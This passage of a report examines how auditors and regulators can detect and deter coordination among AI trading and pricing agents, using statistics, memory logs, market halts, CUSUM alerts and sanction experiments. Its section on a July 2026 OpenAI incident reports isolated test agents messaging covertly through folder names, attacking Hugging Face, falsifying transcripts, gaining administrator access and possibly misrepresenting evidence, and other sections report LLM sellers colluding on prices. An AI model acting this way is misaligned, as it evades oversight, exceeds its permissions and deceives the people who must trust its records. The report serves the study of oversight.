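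### False matches among 499,500 pairs

An auditor who doesn't know which agents to suspect may test every pair for coordination. With 1,000 agents there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 500 pairs by chance. If 20 pairs were coordinating and the test found them all, only 20 of about 520 flags, or about 4 per cent, would be correct.

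Testing for more complicated patterns produces more false flags. Running a Granger test in both directions at ten delays takes 20 tests for each pair and would produce about 10,000 false flags. There are more than 166 million groups of three, and testing each one once would produce about 166,000.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false flag below 5 per cent would require a significance threshold of about 0.00001 per cent for each pair. With 1,000 independent observations per agent, this raises the correlation needed for a flag from about 0.10 to 0.17, so the test would still detect strong coordination but miss weak coordination. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of flags that are false, for example to one in ten, which may be good enough for choosing whom to investigate.

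The auditor can also use January's data to flag pairs and then test only those pairs on February's data. Of the 500 pairs that matched by chance, an average of 0.5 would pass again. But these corrections don't remove pairs that share a model or a news feed, because their correlation is real and would appear in both months.

### Attempts on real market data

The agents and rules were known in the simulations, but they are unknown in most market data. *Unsupervised Detection of Speculative Regimes and the Empirical Audit of Agentic Responsibility* (2026) proposes the Agentic Regime Auditor, which is meant to detect herding by AI agents from prices alone. The paper covers Bitcoin and the S&P 500 fund SPY from 2024 to 2026.

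The method combines two statistics. The first, the Hurst exponent, measures how price moves grow with time. If successive price changes are independent, the exponent is 0.5 and the typical four-day move is 4^0.5, or 2, times the typical one-day move. If moves tend to continue in the same direction, the exponent is higher. At 0.7, the four-day move would be about 2.6 times as large as the one-day move. The second, a Gaussian mixture model, groups periods with similar values. The proposal labels the two groups "Responsible" and "Speculative". It reports that Bitcoin's probability of entering the speculative state was 0.04, four times that of SPY, and that speculative periods had more extreme returns.

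These statistics can't tell AI agents' behaviour from an ordinary change in market conditions. A mixture model sorts any data into as many groups as its user requests, and the abstract mentions no data on which trades AI agents made. Researchers had also found similar patterns years before Robinhood let customers connect agents to their accounts:

- Fernández-Martínez, Sánchez-Granero and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison among some Hurst exponent approaches to predict nascent bubbles*, used this family of exponents to look for herding in S&P 500 shares.
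- *Chaos and Order in the Bitcoin Market* (2018) divided Bitcoin's history into four periods, three of which had exponents significantly different from 0.5.
- *Non-parametric online market regime detection and regime clustering* (2023) found changes in Bitcoin's behaviour in 2019, from late 2020 into 2021, and in mid-2022.

Simple trading rules can produce such patterns too. In the simulated auction of *Understanding Financial Market States Using Artificial Double Auction Market* (2015), extreme returns and long memory appeared when some traders followed price trends and disappeared when all traded on the asset's value.

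*ASRI* (2026), a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, also sorts periods into regimes but interprets them more cautiously. It treats the labels as a description of the data, not as evidence of distinct underlying processes, and notes that the regimes partly reflect an upward trend in one component of the index.

An easy test of The Regime Auditor's central claim would be to check whether its speculative periods were just as common in 2016 as in 2026. If they were, AI agents would be an unlikely explanation. A better test would use records such as EU algorithm codes or a broker's list of agentic accounts to identify agents' orders, and check whether those orders became more alike before a speculative period while other customers' orders didn't.

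Benhamou and colleagues tested a trading strategy on ten exchange-traded funds over 760 weeks and penalised funds that had recently moved with the rest. The strategy's largest loss from a peak fell from 23.6 to 14.1 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the improvement ran from −3.3 to 18.4 percentage points. They describe the shared movement as only a proxy for crowding and say attributing it to AI would require data on holdings and trades.

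Detecting misconduct in real markets is also difficult because nobody has a complete list of the true cases. Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, attribute their detector's limited precision to incomplete enforcement records rather than to a failure of the detector. They may be right, but the data would look the same if many of the alerts were wrong. There isn't even an incomplete list of confirmed cases of coordination between AI agents to learn from.

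### Shared files and memory as channels

Communication records can settle some questions that statistics leave open, if they cover every place where agents can leave information for one another. Suppose two sellers use the same supplier's pricing agent, and the supplier keeps one memory store for all its customers. Seller A's agent saves the note "holding 1.92 until Friday". Seller B's agent retrieves it while looking for advice and also charges 1.92. A message log would not show this exchange, because neither agent sent a message.

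An auditor therefore needs a log of every write to shared memory, message boards and files, with the text, the time and the agent responsible. The log must also include reads, because B could not have responded to the note without retrieving it. The auditor also needs old versions, since A's agent might later change "holding 1.92" to "prices under review". File and folder names can contain messages even if the files are empty. Messages can carry hidden meaning, so even a complete log may not reveal everything agents told one another.

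No seller can assemble this evidence alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes requiring firms that join a shared marketplace to give the marketplace their agents' monitoring data, so that it can look for synchronised prices and related bids across all the agents.

### What the records of 1,200 test agents showed

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 produced an unusually large record of agents communicating without permission. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, not trading in a market, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at the company (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

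The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages by creating folders whose names contained the messages. OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the store and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one research model. Since most shared a model and all had similar tasks, an auditor would expect them to behave alike even without contact. But the messages showed that one agent had assigned work to others, which passed some of it on, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received tasks that originated with this coordinator.

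To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the records for the action that produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the records included only a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did there.

Several things remained uncertain:

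- Some agents had used other channels, including outside services. The investigators thought these carried a small minority of the messages.
- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples found were small tests, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.
- Agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought significant alteration unlikely but couldn't rule it out.
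- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- Nobody knew why a large group of agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

The analysis was another source of error. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misrepresented some of the evidence. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators could request data from the company but had no direct access to its systems. A market regulator would want to make its own copy of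 the shared store before the firm or its agents could change it.

### Attributing coordination to agents and owners

Once an auditor has found coordination, someone must be held responsible for it. Names are a poor way to identify who that is, because agents can choose their own. In the OpenAI incident, an agent called PHASEONE10841 started the message board, and another agent with the same task later named itself after the first. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project.

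Identifying the most active agent does not show that the coordination depended on it. The main coordinator's share of all assignments fell from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent in two days, partly because other coordinators became more active. Removing the main coordinator might have changed little, but an auditor would need to rerun the group without it to find out.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, describe two further problems. First, investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but it is extremely hard to determine which parts of a model or its training produced collusion. Second, if an authority bans "Model A", its developer can change 1 per cent of the model's parameters and release it as "Model A.1". The researchers see no accepted standard for when a modified agent becomes a new one.

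The first problem matters less if the authority holds the firm responsible for the agent's conduct, because the authority then needs to know what the agent did and who ran it, not which numbers inside the model caused the conduct. The auditor can address the second problem by comparing the models' behaviour. Suppose Model A, rerun on 1,000 recorded decisions, repeats its earlier choices 95 per cent of the time. If Model A.1 makes the same choices as Model A in 94 per cent of cases, and unrelated models do so in 60 per cent, the ban on Model A should also apply to Model A.1.

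A match of that kind doesn't show who owns an agent, because another firm might have bought the same model. The auditor needs separate identifiers for the model version, the running copy and the owner, and a record of which copy each new copy came from. If two copies have different owners but the same supplier, the supplier may have caused them to act alike, and the auditor should look at what the supplier told each customer.

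If one firm owns both agents, matching prices may just reflect its pricing policy, but the firm may still be deceiving its customers. A seller could run three shops on a marketplace under different names, so that a buyer who compares their prices thinks three competitors agree on what an item is worth. On an exchange, two agents with one owner can fake activity by trading with each other. The CAT's customer code would reveal this unless the owner traded through two companies. An auditor would then have to find out who controlled the companies before deciding whether the agents were rivals.

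## Monitoring while the market runs: alerts, false alarms and intervention

An investigation into who controlled a group of agents can take months, but a faulty agent can lose a fortune in minutes. What anyone can do about a problem, and which kinds of coordination they could catch, depends on how much time they have:

| Time available | Who acts | On what data | Coordination they could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
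| Before the order leaves the firm | The broker's software | The order, the customer's limits, the broker's own positions | Agents at one broker that trade with each other or jointly exceed a limit |
| Seconds | The exchange's software | Its own order book | None as such, only sudden price moves |
| Minutes to days | Surveillance staff at exchanges and regulators | Orders from many firms, news, past behaviour | Matching quotes, or trades timed to move a price |
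| Months | Regulators, competition authorities, courts | Decision records, messages, costs, replays | Tacit collusion, enforcement, messages in shared files |

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to exchanges have had to check orders automatically before sending them. Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with a mistaken price or size, and apparent duplicates.

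These checks can catch some joint behaviour, but only within one broker. Suppose 10,000 customers' agents read the same headline, and each tries to sell $5,000 of the same share. The orders total $50 million, but each is within its customer's limit, so only a limit on the broker's total would stop them. If the customers were split evenly among 20 brokers, each broker would see only $2.5 million of orders.

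Knight Capital, a large US broker, lacked adequate checks on 1 August 2012. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight was updating its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of Power Peg that counted how many shares the router had already traded, and never retested the rest of the function. In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

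From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then received orders with the reused flag, which started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

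In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million. While the router was still running, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

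The most direct control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router had already bought 500, the control would have blocked the next order. A hard position limit would also have contained the loss. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the router. On average the router added nearly $2.5 million of positions every second, so it would have hit the limit almost at once. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool sent no alerts and didn't display the limits.

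Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The same comparison of incoming and outgoing orders is harder to apply to a language-model agent. A customer's order specifies exactly how many shares to buy, but an instruction to manage a portfolio "prudently" sets no total, so the broker has to rely on limits for such agents.

### Halts within seconds

An exchange can stop trading without knowing who caused the trouble, as CME did for five seconds during the 2010 Flash Crash. This kind of halt depends on the price, so it works the same way whether a thousand agents sell on the same headline or agree to sell. Two market makers that steadily keep their bid and ask quotes too far apart would never trigger it.

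A halt triggered by price moves can also miss a fault whose effects are spread across many stocks. Knight's router traded in 154 stocks. In 75 of them, it made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent, but many of the others probably moved too little to trigger a halt.

The length of the pause matters for slower agents. A language-model agent that takes 30 seconds to reach a decision can still be working from pre-pause prices when a five-second pause ends. Its order then arrives after the market has changed.

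### A detector that adds up evidence

Surveillance staff have minutes or days, so they can wait for weak evidence to accumulate. One standard detector, the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + today's value − normal value − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. Suppose two petrol stations normally earn an average margin of 20 cents a litre, and the auditor sets the allowance at 1 cent. Each day then adds the margin minus 21 to the score, which can't fall below zero. In this invented series, the stations start to coordinate on day 7:

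| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 20 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

An alert set at a score of 3 detects the coordination on day 8 but also gives a false alarm on day 3. Raising the threshold to 6 avoids the false alarm but delays detection to day 9. A test that looked at each day separately couldn't distinguish day 3 from day 7, because the margin was 23 on both.

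Over longer periods, a small change in the threshold makes a large difference to the number of false alarms. Suppose daily margins vary independently in a bell curve, coordination raises them by one standard deviation, and the allowance is half of that. The approximate results are:

| Alert threshold, in standard deviations | Time between false alarms | Delay before detection | False alarms a day across 1,000 markets |
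|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 days | 6 days | 8.5 |
| 4 | 336 days | 8 days | 3 |
| 5 | 930 days | 10 days | 1 |

Waiting four more days removes nearly 90% of the false alarms. That delay is acceptable when monitoring petrol prices, but not for a fault like Knight's, where four more minutes would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

The auditor also needs to know the normal value. If two agents have coordinated since their first day, their margins never differ from their past margins, and the score stays low. An influence that both stations share, such as the football match mentioned earlier, can also raise the score.

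### Why most alerts are false

As with the 499,500 pairs of agents, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when coordination is rare. Suppose a regulator examines one million cases, 100 of them truly coordinated, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
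| Not coordinated | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are correct, fewer than one in 100. At an hour per alert, one analyst would need five to six years to check them all. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent case in 11,000.

Retesting the flagged cases helps here too. A second check with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would leave 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. It should use a different kind of evidence, such as a log of what the agents read, because a football match could cause a false alert in both checks if both used prices.

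The base rate also limits what a regulator can reasonably do with an alert. Retrieving the records of all 10,089 flagged cases would waste a lot of time, and banning all the flagged parties from trading would punish 111 innocent parties for each guilty one.

### Surveillance by regulators

The UK's FCA handles about a billion rows of data a day. In June its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that it was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. By the time of a later speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, the plan was for the agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, so that staff could concentrate on more complex work, according to the National Law Review (2026).

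According to the FCA's *Composing the future*, the data its market staff receive include 400 million order-book messages and 53 million derivative reports a day, and over 8 billion transaction reports a year. At a billion rows a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a million would still produce 1,000 false alerts daily.

Rathi gave no accuracy figures for the agent. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, recommended that the FCA adopt AI agents for supervision and said the FCA would have to set "supervisory tolerances, materiality thresholds and risk appetite". The FCA would face the same choice of threshold as in the petrol example, with firms' reputations at stake. In a June 2026 report on emerging technology, the FCA warned that current systems may miss new forms of manipulation that arise when autonomous agents interact in unintended ways.

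India's market regulator, SEBI, has used an AI alert in a case. In 2026 it took action against a unit of the bank JPMorgan six days after SEBI's surveillance systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction, which sets the day's final prices. Chakraborty and Bhatia, who reported this, attribute the timing to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. They describe an alert from AI and machine-learning tools as "among the factors" behind the case. SEBI officials must review the tools' output before acting on it.

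SEBI has since lifted its trading ban, after impounding the alleged illegal gains, and its investigation continues. Lifting the ban doesn't show whether the allegation is true. Chakraborty and Bhatia's article includes no response from JPMorgan, so it gives only the regulator's side. In July 2025 SEBI also barred the trading firm Jane Street, which denied manipulating an index, and lifted that ban once the firm had deposited the disputed money.

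SEBI took six days to act after the alert, which is fast compared with the nearly five months US regulators took to report on the Flash Crash. But that speed doesn't show whether the alert was right. Judging the tools' accuracy would require knowing how many alerts they produced that month, how many were false, and how much misconduct they missed. The JPMorgan case also concerned one firm's trading, so it doesn't show whether the tools can detect coordination between independent agents.

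Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the example of one million cases, the detector misses 10 coordinated cases among the nearly 990,000 it leaves unflagged. An auditor who examined 1,000 of the unflagged cases at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one of the 10. A more practical method is to insert invented coordinated trades into recorded market data and count how many the detector finds, although real agents may coordinate in ways that the testers didn't think of.

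### Making coordination unprofitable

Since detection is unreliable, a regulator might try to change what agents earn from coordinating. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterrence:

chance of a sanction × expected loss from the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the standard simulated market, each seller earns 0.114 more per round in a cartel than under competition. If a sanction follows in 10 per cent of rounds, it must cost the seller at least 1.14 to cancel that gain. If the chance of a sanction is instead 10 per cent over a whole 20-round period, the sanction must cost at least 22.80, because the seller gains 2.28 in that time. A worse detector requires a larger sanction, which sellers flagged by mistake also pay.

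Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three interventions in this market, with DeepSeek-V3.1 running both sellers for 300 rounds. The first added a line to the prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. In the second, the simulation deducted expected damages from each seller's profit without telling the agents how it calculated them. The third added another seller that chose a random price near the competitive level each round.

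Garra used two prompts, one telling agents not to undermine profitability and the other pointing out that lower prices usually sell more. The collusion index here comes from prices in the last 50 rounds:

| Intervention | Index, "profitability" prompt | Index, "lower prices" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random entrant | −0.37 | −0.57 |

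Only the first prompt produced high prices to begin with. The warning removed more than half of the excess, and the damages removed most of it. A third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to about 1.39, so Garra gave that market its own benchmarks. The agents priced below even that level, so they gave up profit, which firms might not tolerate for long.

The damages grew with the size and persistence of the overcharge. Garra's formula combines a chance of detection, based on the last 25 rounds, with a running total of recent harm. At a steady cartel price of 1.92, the penalty is about 0.16 of each seller's 0.337 profit, which leaves less than the Nash profit of 0.223. At 1.70, the penalty is only about 0.04 of a 0.304 profit. Two sellers holding that price would each keep about 0.265, so moderate collusion would still be more profitable than the Nash price. Prices fell further than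 the penalty alone would require, perhaps because the agents hadn't worked out which prices were most profitable.

Garra acknowledges that these results are exploratory. They come from one model, with seven runs per prompt for each intervention. The significance tests compare the two prompts with each other, not the regulated markets with the unregulated one. The damages also depend on the Nash price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

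### Public rules and logged sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a fuller system of enforcement in a different market. Two firms each chose how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the goods between them. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. They ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and published rules with automatic sanctions.

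Under the third regime, a program without a language model checked each round for four signs: firms changing output together, output becoming suspiciously similar, one firm dominating a good, and a firm specialising in one good. It could then warn a firm, fine it 35 to 100 per cent of the round's profit, or suspend it. Firms could earn credits against fines by returning to competitive behaviour. The system recorded each case, with its evidence and sanction, in an append-only log and told both firms their status every round.

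| Regime | Average severity, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Rules and sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

All six pairings improved under the sanctions. The written ban made little difference overall, and average severity rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini. Garra's warning worked better, but it mentioned penalties and was tested with different models in a different market. In both studies, changing the agents' profits worked better than changing their prompts.

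The system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The researchers set its thresholds to keep false positives low, but they didn't run it on firms known to be competing, so the number of unjustified fines is unknown. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly aggressive sanctions can discourage legitimate cooperation.

Another weakness is the measure of success. The severity score is based on dominance and specialisation, the same signs that triggered the sanctions, so agents could have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. The score can also rate harmless behaviour as severe. In the earlier experiment that the researchers tried to replicate, each firm has a unit cost of 40 for one good and 50 for the other, and a good's price is 100 minus half its total output. Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper good and 27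 of the other, and the price would be about 63. If they instead made 80 and 5, a split that agents in that experiment often reached, the price would fall to 57.50 and the firms would earn slightly less than under competition, yet the score would be 4, the most severe.

Profits fell by 16 per cent under the sanctions, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines. A better test would report what buyers paid and include firms that coordinate in ways the four signs don't cover. The researchers warn that firms could game fixed thresholds. They also tested only two firms, which couldn't send each other messages.

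Garra's damages and these sanctions both rely on a detector, so false alarms would be harmful in a real market. Admitting a new competitor avoids this problem, and there is real-world evidence that it can work. Idowu and colleagues cite a study of three French mobile operators that had jointly held back from offering cheap plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands.

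A regulator can't always find a willing entrant, though, and an entrant that uses the same kind of agent as its rivals may cooperate with them instead of competing. Garra's entrant chose its prices at random, so it couldn't learn to cooperate. In the simulations by Keppo and colleagues described earlier, three patient language-model sellers raised prices further than two did.
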